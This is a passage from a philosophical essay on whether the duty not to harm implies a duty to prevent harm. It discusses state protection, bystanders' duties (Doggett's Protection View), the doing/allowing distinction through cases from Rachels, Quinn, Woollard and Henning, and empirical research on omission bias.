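The argument from self-help is harder to answer. States forbid people to use force in many situations where they might otherwise protect themselves or others. Hosein imagines a divorced mother who has good reason to believe that her son's father is abusing him. The law forbids her to take the boy herself, so she has to call the authorities, who arrive too late to prevent brain damage. Someone who ties your hands while another man attacks you with a baseball bat shares responsibility for your broken legs. The state seems to share responsibility for the boy's injury in the same way, because it stopped his mother from protecting him.

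Hosein first replies that sharing responsibility for a danger doesn't make the duty to prevent it as weighty as the duty not to harm. Even if the driver had supplied the harpoon that sank the five people's raft, it would be wrong for her to run over the man in the road to reach them. This seems right, but it doesn't settle the mother's case, since saving her son didn't require killing anyone. Hosein also replies that states may fairly restrict self-help because everyone is safer when one impartial body enforces the law, and that a state that fairly exposes someone to a risk doesn't wrong him if the harm then occurs. This is convincing when no competent police force could have saved the victim, but much less so when officials have a thick file on the father and leave the boy with him, because the restriction was fair only on the understanding that they would act.

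Hosein accepts that states may take on a special responsibility to protect their citizens in return for obedience, but he denies that this makes failing to protect someone as bad as harming them. He uses a case from Michael Moore, in which a father killed his eight-year-old son with poisoned Halloween candy to collect on a life insurance policy. Suppose the boy's mother had an antidote but withheld it to collect on a policy of her own. Both parents would have had a special responsibility for him, and both would have behaved appallingly, but Moore and Hosein think the father would have behaved worse.

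None of this supports the decision in *DeShaney*. Hosein sets aside the view that a state has no duties to aid people, and defends only the claim that its duties not to harm are weightier than its duties to aid. That fits *Osman* quite well. The European judges insisted that police must respect due process and people's other rights when they prevent crime. Police may have to watch a dangerous teacher, and may arrest him on good evidence, but they may not lock him up on a hunch, even if doing so would save a life.

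### Vegan, Omnivore, Pacifist and Abuser

The police owe protection because of their office, but Doggett asks about people without one. He assumes for the sake of argument that eating meat is wrong, though he doesn't believe it. In his main case, Vegan and Omnivore are having dinner together. Vegan could throw away Omnivore's beef burrito while she is in the restroom, but he lets her eat it. That seems permissible. In another case, Pacifist knows that his friend Abuser abuses children but never stops him. That seems clearly wrong. Doggett wants to know why people have to stop some wrongs but not others.

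Uncertainty can't explain every permission to let someone else do wrong. It may explain why Vegan should leave someone's dinner alone, since he isn't sure that eating meat is wrong, and binning the dinner might be wrong too. But Doggett is quite sure that his friend Bob shouldn't tell his mother trivial lies, and equally sure that he himself needn't disconnect the phone to stop him. Uncertainty can also count in favour of stepping in, for example if someone is about to drive over a box that is the size and shape of a baby.

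Another explanation is that Vegan should respect Omnivore's autonomy. It is her dinner, and she might reasonably ask what right he has to police it. But Abuser could say much the same about his home life, and nobody would think that this excused Pacifist. Suppose, too, that Omnivore doesn't care which burrito she has, would enjoy many other dishes on the menu as much, and will never think about the ethics of meat unless somebody stops her. Steering her towards the kale would deprive her of nothing valuable, but Doggett thinks that Vegan still needn't do it.

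Vegan may let Omnivore eat even when there is no friendship that correcting her could damage. In Doggett's example, they are strangers on a plane, Vegan from Ghana and Omnivore from Australia, who will never meet again. Doggett also stipulates that Omnivore won't order another burrito later, so Vegan may let her eat even though intervening would not be futile.

The remaining explanation is that preventing wrongs can be too burdensome. Anyone who had to prevent every wrong he came across would have no time for anything else, and Vegan would have to intervene constantly in a restaurant. Even a single attempt can be too much to ask if Abuser will beat up anyone who interferes. But on the plane, Vegan could easily get Omnivore to choose something else, and Doggett thinks that Vegan need not prevent even this wrong.

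Readers may feel less sure of this last judgment than of the others. Vegan is now watching a stranger do something wrong that she doesn't particularly want to do, and he could prevent it by recommending the kale. Some people will think that he should. If they are right, burden may account for all the permissions, either alone or together with the other explanations, in which case Doggett's own explanation is unnecessary.

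His explanation begins with a case in which Vegan may not stay quiet. He and Omnivore are choosing between McDonald's and La Tavola Marche, a restaurant where part of the experience is killing the chicken that you will have for dinner. Doggett thinks that Vegan should argue against La Tavola Marche and stop them from going there if he can, because a chicken will otherwise die. At McDonald's, or on the plane, the animal is already dead, and Doggett doesn't think that one more order leads to any further deaths. (He thinks that eating meat might still be wrong as a symbol of support for killing animals.)

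He admits that this claim about McDonald's is controversial, and cites Singer and Kagan among those who have argued against it. He also makes the weaker claim that even if the burger has a victim, the animal will die whatever Vegan does, just as a firing squad's victim will die if only one of the shooters is stopped.

### The Protection View

Doggett concludes from these cases that it is wrong for a bystander to let someone do wrong only if the wrong has a victim and the bystander owes that victim protection from it. On this view, whenever both conditions are met, they make it wrong for the bystander to let it happen. There is no such victim on the plane, but Pacifist owes the children protection.

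On this view, people who witness the same wrong can also have different duties to prevent it. A spectator at a college baseball game who sees the pitcher doctor the ball may keep it to himself, but the umpire may not, because he owes the players protection from cheating. In another of Doggett's cases, a father tells his daughter that Santa is real, and she is old enough for her classmates to laugh at her for believing it. She has a complaint against her mother, who let the lie stand, but not against a cousin who knew the truth and said nothing.

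It follows that the size of a wrong doesn't directly determine whether a bystander must stop it. Doggett thinks that people may spend their evenings reading, even though most of them could do something about child neglect, such as becoming foster parents. But if your friend wants to throw a feeble punch at another friend, you shouldn't let him, even if punching people is a deep expression of who he is. A consequentialist would find it very strange that you must prevent the lesser wrong but not the greater one. Doggett's explanation is that you owe the intended victim protection from the punch, but you don't owe every neglected child a home.

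One objection is that the view is circular. On this view, it is wrong for Pacifist to let Abuser go on because Pacifist owes the children protection. But if he owes them protection because it would be wrong to let Abuser go on, Doggett has explained nothing.

Doggett replies that the duty to protect doesn't depend on anyone doing wrong. Suppose a tiger is about to eat Damon, and will run away if you raise the alarm. You must raise it, though the tiger is doing nothing wrong. Doggett thinks that whatever makes it wrong to leave Damon to the tiger also makes it wrong to leave him to a murderer.

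Doggett adapts another case from Jeff McMahan. A murderer is about to push ten people off a cliff, and at another cliff falling rocks are about to crush ten others. You can save only one group. Doggett says that you should save one group, that you may choose either, and that your reason would be the same whichever group you saved. Since there is no wrongdoer at the rockslide, the reason can't be that it is wrong to let people do wrong.

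Some philosophers would save the murderer's victims first because they think the wrongness of a killing adds to the reason to prevent it. Doggett's reply is compatible with this view, since it requires only that you would have to save the people under the rocks if they were the only ones in danger.

But the objector can still ask why you owe Damon protection from the tiger. If the answer is that it would be wrong to let the tiger eat him, the explanation is circular again, and this version doesn't assume that the attacker does wrong, so the tiger example doesn't refute it. Doggett could insist that the explanation runs only one way: it is wrong to leave Damon there because you owe him help. That is plausible, but it also makes everything depend on when people owe each other help. For this reason Doggett concedes that there is "something to" the objection. He says that these are hard questions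 and that he hasn't answered them in detail.

Some of Doggett's own cases are hard to settle. Suppose one parent hits a child to make her study and another taunts a child for the same reason. By convention, strangers sometimes owe the first child protection but seem to owe the second none. Doggett doesn't think it is clear what we really owe either child. Some of his devout Christian friends would pull him out of the way of a bus but make no effort to save him from Hell. He suggests, without developing the point, that they may owe him protection from the bus but not from Hell.

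So the Protection View doesn't settle whether the neighbour must knock. Unlike the burrito case, the theft has a victim, but the neighbour may not owe her protection. Raz's theory suggests comparing the owner's interest in keeping her bicycle with what protecting it would require of this particular neighbour. Knocking on the glass requires almost nothing, so even a modest interest might be enough to create a duty. Sitting up every night to guard the porch would require far more, and only somebody who had promised to do it would owe her that. This is a sensible answer, but it makes the third view look more like the moderate form of the second, with its separate duty to help. The main remaining difference is that, on the third view, a neighbour who fails to knock wrongs the owner rather than merely being less helpful than she should have been.

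### When a bystander has to stand back

If Vegan owes nobody protection, the Protection View permits him to let Omnivore eat her burrito, but it doesn't forbid him to throw it away. Any duty not to interfere must come from something else. Doggett suggests that autonomy and friendship may sometimes explain such a duty, though he doesn't need them to explain why Vegan may let her eat.

In his work on the right to do wrong, Waldron thinks that people can act wrongly and still have a right that nobody stop them. His examples include a lottery winner who spends everything on racehorses and champagne and refuses to help a desperately deserving charity, a man who coldly refuses to tell a stranger the time, and someone who canvasses for an organisation that he knows has racist leanings. The right gives other people a duty not to interfere, but it doesn't make the act permissible.

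Many philosophers have thought a right to do wrong absurd. Laitinen (2012), in *Oikeus toimia väärin?* ("A right to act wrongly?"), lists William Godwin among them, as well as John Mackie and David Lyons, who define moral rights in a way that rules out such a right. Abraham Lincoln argued that if slavery is wrong, nobody can have a right to it. Waldron, Ronald Dworkin and Raz think there can be a right to do wrong.

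Lincoln was plainly right about slavery, but slaves have claims against their owners, and these would defeat any right the owners had to be left alone. The stranger who wants to know the time has no comparable claim. Doggett thinks that in all of Waldron's examples, either the act has no victim or bystanders don't owe the victim any protection. The lottery winner is the most doubtful case. If Shue is right that people deprived of food have a right to aid, they may have a claim on some of the champagne money. Someone may then have a duty to collect it, most likely through taxes.

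Seana Shiffrin's work on accommodation gives a further reason not to intervene. In her sense, accommodating people means leaving them room to make their own choices, even bad ones, and putting up with some of the consequences. Doggett draws on her when he suggests that Vegan's restraint might give Omnivore more options and a sense of having them. It might also let Omnivore respond to the actual reasons against eating meat, rather than to the prospect of Vegan making a scene. Shiffrin also warns that people who refused to let any wrong go would have to watch one another constantly and keep a tally of everyone's failings. This moral "bean-counting", as she calls it, would be miserable both for the people keeping the tally and for those being watched.

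These are good reasons for Vegan to leave the burrito alone. They are much weaker when the wrong has a victim who could ask, as Doggett puts it, "What about me?" The neighbour shouldn't spy on the whole street in case somebody is thinking about theft, but she has already seen this thief with a hand on the bicycle. His freedom to choose for himself doesn't include deciding what happens to the owner's property.

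## Is doing harm worse than allowing it?

On the first view, doing harm is no worse than allowing it, so any reason that excuses the neighbour from knocking must also be strong enough to excuse the thief. If doing harm is worse, she may still have a duty to stop him, but a weaker reason can outweigh it. Having to leave a feverish child alone upstairs might be enough.

People mean different things by "worse". In *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, Liu distinguishes the claim that doing harm makes a person more blameworthy than allowing it from the claim that it takes a greater good to justify doing harm than allowing it. The neighbour needs to know whether the second claim is true, because that determines what can outweigh her duty.

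Fiona Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* illustrates the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. A mountain rescue worker is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees Charlie trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, the two men will die, so she may drive on. If instead the boulder is blocking the road, and she can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it onto Charlie, Woollard thinks she must not push it, although in both cases one man dies and two live if she reaches the hospital in time.

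### Smith and Jones

The best-known argument that doing harm is no worse than allowing it uses a pair of cases James Rachels published in 1975. Smith will inherit a lot of money if his six-year-old cousin dies. He creeps into the bathroom while the boy is in the bath, drowns him and makes it look like an accident. Jones creeps in on his own cousin with the same plan, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands there, ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary, and watches him drown.

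Rachels thinks that Jones behaved just as badly as Smith, and that it would be grotesque for Jones to plead that he only let the boy die. Since the only difference between the cases is that Smith kills and Jones lets die, Rachels concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. If most killings are worse than most failures to save, something else must make them worse.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scott Hill denies that the cases are properly matched. Jones could choose between killing his cousin and letting him die, but Smith could not, because his cousin was in no danger until Smith arrived. Hill adds a case in which a man finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him rather than let him drown. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than either Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

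Frances Kamm imagines that killing either man afterwards would bring the child back to life. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones, so the two can't be morally alike.

Neither reply is likely to persuade someone who agrees with Rachels. Hill's man does seem worse, but perhaps only because he goes out of his way to kill a boy who is already dying, which suggests that he wants to kill for its own sake. Anyone who sees no difference between Smith and Jones in the bathroom may see none in Kamm's test either.

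Shelly Kagan raises a more general objection. Rachels assumes that if the difference between killing and letting die ever matters, it must matter in every matched pair. That would follow if each morally relevant fact added a fixed amount to a total. Kagan questions whether they add, since they might instead multiply or combine in some other way, and a fact could then matter a great deal in one setting and not at all in another. Rachels's method would also support the opposite conclusion, since the two boulder cases seem about as well matched as the bathtub cases, and they suggest that killing *is* worse. Kagan criticizes Rachels's argument against the distinction even though he rejects the distinction himself.

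Warren Quinn's reply is the most useful here. He thinks that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but that we can infer little from this about how bad it is when there is no justification. He compares your right to keep the police out of your home with your right to keep other citizens out. The right against the police is easier to override, because they sometimes have good reason to come in. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a burglar. Smith and Jones both act for money, which doesn't justify what either does, so they can be equally bad even if killing is harder to justify than letting someone die.

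Henning (2025) makes a related point about runaway trolleys in *Killing, letting die, and normative inertia*. If you can steer a trolley towards one person, towards another, or onto an empty track, it hardly matters which person you let it hit, because you should have used the empty track. Jones also had a harmless option, since he could have lifted the boy out of the water. The difference between killing and letting die matters when somebody will die whatever you do.

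So the distinction may not help the neighbour much. If she owes the owner any help at all, and could have stopped the thief by knocking but couldn't be bothered, she has no justification for doing nothing. Then it doesn't matter that failing to prevent a theft needs less justification than committing one.

Rodgers (2019), in *The Equivalence Thesis and the (In)Significance of Violating Negative Rights*, gives a version of the bathtub cases that is closer to theft. Andrews and a rival colleague will each receive $200 if they hand in a form. Andrews throws her rival's form behind a cabinet. Brown sneaks into an office to do the same to a rival, but a gust of wind blows the form behind the cabinet first, and she leaves it there. Andrews surely owes her colleague $200, but it isn't obvious that Brown owes anything.

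Rodgers argues that anyone who agrees with Rachels and also thinks people have only rights against interference must accept the implausible claim that violating a right made Andrews's act no worse. One could avoid this by saying that Andrews's act was no worse than Brown's but left Andrews with a debt, which is a separate matter. Or one could say that Brown also violated a right, because her colleague had a right to a little help, but this would bring us back to the third view.

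### Drawing the line

Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should be able to say what it is. The difference may not be that the thief causes the loss and the neighbour doesn't, because people also seem to cause things by failing to act. If you let your houseplants die of thirst, you seem to have caused their deaths, since they would have lived if you had watered them. Most current theories of causation imply that you did. One exception is the theory that a cause has to pass energy or momentum to its effect, which would mean that the neighbour causes nothing. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out, the problem then becomes one about responsibility, because if a parent who never teaches a child to read doesn't cause the child's illiteracy, people can be responsible for things they don't cause.

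A more promising idea is to ask whether the harm would still have happened without the agent, as Weinrib does with the man who didn't throw the rope. Philosophers have proposed several tests of this kind, but each has problems. Kagan describes a king whose younger brother has squandered his inheritance and begs for food. The king refuses and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have had the throne and plenty to eat, so a test based on non-existence implies that the king killed him, which is plainly false.

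We could instead distinguish doing harm from allowing it by whether the harm would have happened in the agent's absence, but Frances Howard-Snyder offers a counterexample. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. The test wrongly implies that Franz merely allowed the prisoner to die. It also wrongly implies that our thief merely allowed harm whenever a second thief was waiting behind him.

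Woollard thinks these tests all wrongly assume that a person does harm only if the harm would not have happened without him. Franz tortured the prisoner to death, so he did harm even if someone else would have done the same in his place.

Jonathan Bennett draws the line another way, by considering all the ways a person could have moved. If most of those movements would have avoided the harm, she does the harm, and if most would have led to it, she allows it. Quinn objects with a case in which Henry is in a room where dust is settling on an electrical circuit. If Henry stays perfectly still, the dust will close the circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill, but any movement would prevent this. By Bennett's count, Henry kills Bill by sitting still, though most of us would say that he lets Bill die. Bennett replies that people can kill by keeping still, for example if they are sitting on somebody's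 chest. Even if he is right about Henry, his distinction doesn't support the view that doing harm is worse, because it is hard to see why the number of other ways to move should matter in itself.

Philippa Foot distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the series of events that leads to the harm. She counts starting the series, or keeping it going when it would have stopped, as doing harm. She counts removing something that would have stopped the series, or failing to stop it, as allowing harm. The thief starts the events that lead to the owner losing her bicycle, while the neighbour fails to stop them.

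Quinn raises a difficulty using the case of a man who usually lights his elderly neighbour's furnace. One cold day the man rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour freezes. The man seems to have allowed this death, but it is odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger when the man left. Woollard replies that the timing doesn't matter as long as the series of events is suitably independent of the man. She admits that Foot never explains what "independent" means here, and it can't mean that the man's behaviour made no difference.

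Quinn proposes that a person does harm when her most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows it when her most direct contribution is a failure to act. The rescue worker is doing something when she drives past Charlie, but he dies because she doesn't free him, so she allows his death. This proposal gets the easy cases right, but it doesn't define an action. We still need a reason to count pushing a boulder as an action rather than as a failure to leave the boulder where it was.

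### What belongs to whom

In her 2015 book *Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard tries to complete Foot's account and explain why the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters. As Blair (2015) explains in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard calls a fact "substantial" if it is about a change or addition to the world, such as "he pushed the car", rather than about something that didn't happen or wasn't there, such as "no rock was in the way". A person does harm if an unbroken chain of substantial facts leads from her behaviour to the harm, and allows it if the chain runs through an absence.

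On Woollard's account, some absences count as substantial because they are contrary to what we normally take for granted. If Smith uses a machine to suck the oxygen out of Jones's house, Jones dies from an absence of oxygen, but Smith has obviously killed him. Blair doubts that what is normal can settle whether an absence is substantial. Suppose a bomb that uses up the surrounding oxygen has been used for so long in a war that nobody finds suffocation surprising any more. Woollard's account would then imply that a soldier who detonates one merely allows people to suffocate. That can't be right, and Blair suspects that stabbing would raise the same problem in a place where stabbings are common.

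Her explanation of why the line matters is more convincing, and Blair agrees. It starts from the idea that your body belongs to you. If other people could damage it whenever that would do more good than harm, it would not really be yours. Quinn had already argued that a person has no real say over his body if his say counts only when he stands to lose more than others stand to gain. Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't favour rights against interference in particular, because we could also give people some say by putting rights over the upper half of the body ahead of rights over the lower half.

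Woollard argues that something belongs to you only if others must not interfere with it and you are free to use it without first checking whether somebody else needs it more. A car isn't yours if strangers may take it apart, or if you must hand it over each morning to whoever has the longest journey. On this view, a prohibition on doing harm protects what you own from interference, and a permission to allow harm protects your freedom to use it.

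This permits the neighbour to allow less harm than one might expect. Woollard thinks that people must make substantial sacrifices in a rare emergency that they are personally caught up in, even if that means a broken arm, and must also give regular, modest amounts to people in lasting need. Neither requirement takes away a person's control over her own life, and a duty to knock on a window wouldn't either.

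Liu offers a different explanation, designed to be acceptable to consequentialists. Whether someone kills you or lets you die, you lose your life and your authority over it. But a killer also interferes unjustly with your authority over yourself, which Liu counts as a separate evil. To show that it is separate, he imagines a neuroscientist who aims a mind-control device at you, but the device doesn't work. You have lost nothing, yet the scientist has wronged you. Killing therefore involves one more evil than letting die, so it needs more justification.

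An obvious reply to Liu is that a drowning man has a kind of authority over the person holding the rope, and that the person interferes with that authority by walking away. Liu can't just assert that only authority over oneself counts, since that is close to what he set out to prove. But his argument shows that a consequentialist can accept some asymmetry between doing and allowing harm without accepting constraints in the usual sense. The asymmetry is modest, because Liu leaves open whether killing one person is harder to justify than letting five die.

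Some duties may also fall between the duty not to do harm and the ordinary duty to prevent it. Jason Hanna discusses a woman who has poisoned someone's teapot and can still warn him before he drinks from it. If she must choose between warning him and saving five strangers from drowning, she should apparently warn him, although someone who can save either one person or five should normally save the five. So her duty to prevent this death is stronger than an ordinary duty to rescue. Yet it is weaker than the duty not to kill, because she may not run over an unconscious man on a narrow road to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. A thief who has second thoughts at the end of the street is in the same position, so his duty to take the bicycle back is stronger than any duty a bystander has.

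### Switching off an alarm

Suppose the porch has an alarm, and somebody switches it off an hour before the thief arrives. She hasn't touched the bicycle. Has she done harm to the owner or allowed it?

Someone who removes a barrier between a person and a harm may be doing harm or merely allowing it. Philosophers usually discuss this using the example of a safety net. In Jeff McMahan's version, a man jumps from a burning building towards a net a firefighter has placed below. If the man's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills him. But if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, McMahan thinks he merely lets the man die. Likewise, an enemy who sneaks into a hospital and turns off a patient's respirator kills him, while a doctor who turns it off with proper authority lets him die.

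McMahan says that removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if two conditions hold:

- The person who removes the barrier also provided it.
- The barrier needs further effort from her to keep working, or it has not yet begun to work.

Woollard asks instead whose barrier it is. Taking the net away does harm if it belongs to the man who jumped, if its owner has authorised its use to protect him, or if he has some other claim to it that doesn't rest just on his needing it. If it belongs to the person who takes it away and he has no such claim, she merely allows the harm.

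The two accounts often agree, but an alarm can separate them. Suppose that the neighbour is the one who switches it off, that it runs on its own battery, and that it would have driven the thief away. Here is how each account seems to apply:

| The alarm | McMahan | Woollard |
|---|---|---|
| The owner bought it | Doing harm | Doing harm |
| The neighbour lent it, and no thief has come yet | Allowing harm | Allowing harm |
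| The neighbour lent it, and it is ringing as the thief backs away | Doing harm | Allowing harm |
| The neighbour gave it to the owner as a present, and no thief has come yet | Allowing harm | Doing harm |

Woollard seems right about the alarm given as a gift. Once the neighbour has given it away, she has no more right to disable it than a stranger has, and it shouldn't matter that she paid for it. So ownership matters more than who installed the alarm. McMahan has the stronger argument when the alarm is already ringing. The neighbour may want her alarm back, but if she silences it while the thief is still at the gate, saying that she only allowed the theft sounds like a weak defence.

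Other philosophers have tried to treat all such cases alike. On Quinn's and Bennett's accounts, removing a barrier is always doing harm, because the person acts and harm follows. Their opponents have a good counterexample, in which your accountant misunderstands you and is about to give a tenth of your income to a starving village, and you call him to stop it. You have acted, and people will die, but you have no more killed them than someone who never gave.

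Samuel Rickless instead counts removing a barrier as allowing harm. He argues that the enemy with the net seems to be a killer only because he is so malicious. Woollard tests this with cases in which everyone has the same motive. A man needs a net to save his wife, who is trapped in another burning building. If he takes his own net, he lets the first man die, which is permissible. If he takes the first man's net, he kills him. The contrast remains without any malice, so malice can't fully explain it.

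Others, including Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, treat removing a barrier to harm as distinct from both doing and allowing harm. Barry and Øverland also rank the three. They hold that people must bear a greater burden to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely allowing harm, and a greater one still to avoid doing harm. This ranking would fit the case of the neighbour who takes back her own alarm on the night of the theft because she doesn't want it to get wet. Her behaviour seems worse than never having lent it, but not as bad as stealing.

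Whether an act does harm or allows it matters a good deal when we ask if a duty not to cause harm implies a duty to prevent it. If switching off the owner's alarm counts as doing harm, the duty not to harm people already forbids it, and we don't need a duty to prevent harm to explain why it was wrong. If the neighbour takes back her own alarm, only some duty to protect the owner could forbid it. But when we use ownership to decide whether an act does harm or allows it, we have already settled part of what people owe one another, so we can't then use that distinction as an independent foundation for property rights.

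### Staying on course

Henning thinks philosophers are mistaken to look for what makes killing worse than letting die. Suppose a trolley is about to kill one person, and you could divert it so that it kills someone else instead. According to Henning, you may not divert it because that would be *no better*, and you may change course only if doing so is better.

Henning begins with a case about money. Joel is about to receive a $100 bill, drawn at random from a pile of good ones. He points at one bill in the pile and asks for it to be replaced. This is odd, because it takes effort and he has nothing to gain. Decisions also take time and effort, and Henning argues that a rational person limits both by following a simple rule: leave things as they are unless some of the outcomes you make more likely are better than some of those you make less likely.

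To state the rule exactly, let *K* be what the person already knows, and let the probabilities given *K* alone describe what will happen if she makes no further decision. An act *H* promotes outcome *B* at the expense of outcome *A* when both of these hold:

- P(*B* | *H* and *K*) > P(*B* | *K*)
- P(*A* or *B* | *H* and *K*) ≤ P(*A* or *B* | *K*)

*H* makes *B* more likely without making it more likely that either *A* or *B* will happen, so *B*'s added probability comes from *A*. Such an act is rational only if at least one outcome it makes more likely is better than at least one it makes less likely.

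This example applies the rule to the street, using invented probabilities. The bicycle at number 12 is as good as the owner's, and the person it belongs to would miss it just as much.

| The neighbour | Owner's bicycle stolen | Number 12's stolen | Nothing stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sends the thief to number 12 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Knocks on the glass | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

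If she sends the thief to number 12, the chance of a theft there rises from 0 to 0.9, while the chance that one of the two bicycles is stolen stays at 0.9. The rule forbids this because it makes one theft more likely and another, which is no worse, less likely. If she knocks, she makes "nothing stolen" more likely and a theft less likely. That is an improvement, so the rule allows it.

Henning adds a moral premise to this argument about rationality. He holds that an act is wrong if it would be rational only on the assumption that saving one person's life matters less than saving another's, unless there is some special reason for the assumption. Nobody has to accept a justification that ranks her as inferior. Someone who diverts the trolley treats the person on the side track as the better one to lose. But a captain whose lifeboat has one free place may take either of two castaways, because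 both will drown if he does nothing, and either rescue is an improvement.

Henning can also explain some puzzling cases of withdrawn aid. Two trolleys are heading for two people, a stranger on the left track and your friend on the right. A boulder on the left track will save the stranger, and you may not move it to the right track to save your friend. But suppose you put the boulder there yourself, and only then noticed the other trolley and your friend. Henning thinks you may now move it. A rule for avoiding needless decisions has to allow for unexpected news, and once you learn about your friend, you are back in the captain's position. If you had known about your friend when you placed the boulder, you would have to leave it where it was.

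This explanation rules out moving a harm from one person to another, but it gives no excuse to a bystander who could simply prevent a harm and would rather not. Henning says that it doesn't make letting people die generally less bad than killing them, and that it is no defence against very demanding moral views.

It also doesn't explain why the rescue worker must not push the boulder onto Charlie, at least for anyone who thinks that two deaths are worse than one. On that view, pushing the boulder would be an improvement because it saves two people, so Henning's principles would allow it. Henning is inclined to deny that the survival of more people is better in the relevant sense.

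### An extension of property?

The asymmetry between doing and allowing harm looks a lot like the rules of property. I needn't lend you my car, but you may not take it. Perhaps people treat lives and welfare in the same way, as things that others may not take but needn't supply. Rules of property help people with different aims share scarce things without fighting, but they don't direct goods to where they would do the most good. If our intuitions about harm grew out of such rules, it would be a mistake to treat them as evidence that a death by killing is a worse event than a death from neglect.

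It is hard to tell whether rules against killing were modelled on property rules. Rules against killing may well have come first, with property rules modelled on them, or both could have come from a general need to live together without constant violence. Property rules also have exceptions in emergencies. Most people think you may take a stranger's car if nothing else will get an injured man to hospital, so even a morality built entirely on property might require easy rescues.

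The suggestion also relies on much the same ideas as Woollard's argument. She thinks that nothing could belong to us without the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm, and that this justifies the asymmetry. Someone else could see in the same connection only a useful habit that people apply too widely. We can't settle which view is right by tracing the history of the intuition, because the answer depends on whether it is important for people to have bodies and lives of their own.

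### Experiments on omissions

Psychologists have tested whether people judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (1991), Spranca, Minsk and Baron gave 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania two main stories with several endings each. In one story, John is playing the tennis star Ivan Lendl in the final of a club tournament, and knows that Lendl is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing while Lendl orders it. In the other, Ellen sees a car accident and wants to protect the driver at fault, who lives in her town. She either tells the police that the other driver was to blame or keeps quiet.

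The students rated John's and Ellen's morality on a scale from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100 (as immoral as possible in the situation). They saw the endings side by side so that they would understand that the intention was the same in each, and they wrote down their reasons. They often rated the harmful omission as less immoral than the harmful act, and those who did tended to say that omissions don't cause outcomes.

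Spranca and colleagues called this "omission bias" because they assumed, based on arguments by Bennett, Singer and others, that acts and omissions are morally equivalent when intentions and results are the same. The experiment did not test this assumption, so a reader who rejects those arguments can accept every rating in the study and still conclude that the students were right.

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 American participants recruited online. This time each person saw only one ending of each story, so nobody could compare an act with the matching omission. People still judged the act more immoral, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the accident story, which is a moderate effect. They also awarded the victim more compensation when the harm came from an act.

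But participants in the replication also thought that John and Ellen intended the harm less when they said nothing, by 0.28 and 0.58 standard deviations. If people read a weaker intention into an omission, their milder judgment may partly reflect that. The 1991 design avoided this problem by showing the endings together. Ellen's case is also complicated because she lies to the police in one version and merely keeps quiet in the other. Someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself would judge the lie more harshly even if doing harm were no worse than allowing it.

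The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations between responses to action and inaction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's decisions. Some tests suggested that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, so the true average may be smaller.

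DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) propose in *The omission strategy* that people choose harmful omissions over harmful acts because of how others will judge them. If so, a person's choice of an omission, such as keeping quiet, may reflect the reaction she expects more than her own view of right and wrong.

Other experiments raise doubts about the intuitions themselves. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600, one with a certain outcome and one a gamble. 72% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22% did when it was described as letting 400 die. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, found that this sort of rewording shifts moral judgments by about half a standard deviation, or 0.22 standard deviations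 after correction for publication bias.

Some philosophers suspect that we prefer allowing harm to doing it because we treat losses as worse than missed gains. On this view, we see a killing as a loss and a failure to rescue as a missed gain. Kamm replies with a case in which a driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of snakes reaches the town. The driver can arrive in time only by running over a healthy man in the road. All six stand to lose lives they now have, yet it still seems wrong to run him over. So the difference between losses and missed gains can't fully explain the preference.

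Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that people's moral opinion of someone's behaviour affects whether they classify it as doing or allowing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A later study by Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues found something similar for end-of-life decisions. This finding should worry philosophers most, because if we say that a doctor "let the patient die" partly because we already approve of what he did, we can't then cite the letting as our reason for approving. McMahan's example of the enemy and the firefighter may have the same problem, so we have good reason to prefer examples like Woollard's two nets, where the man has the same motive both times.

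None of this shows that doing harm is no worse than allowing it. People's judgments about boulders and alarms could be unreliable in unusual cases and still be sound in ordinary ones. The experiments also can't support the distinction just by showing that most people believe in it.

The cases of John and Ellen also don't show what the neighbour must do. Like Smith and Jones, they mean harm and have no decent excuse, and the ratings measure how much participants blamed them. To test Quinn's claim, an experimenter would have to describe a bystander who would lose something by helping, and ask how large that loss must be before she may stay where she is.

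## Is there a reason to stop a wrong apart from the harm it does?

A theft is nearly always harmful as well as wrong, so it is hard to tell whether the neighbour has any reason to stop the thief that doesn't also apply to the gale. If she does, that reason comes directly from the prohibition on theft.

Philosophers try to isolate this reason by imagining wrongs that do more good than harm. A bystander who stopped one would make things worse overall, so if she should stop it anyway, the reason can't be the results. Only deontologists think an act can be wrong when it does more good than harm, and they have long had trouble defending that view.

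### The paradox of deontology

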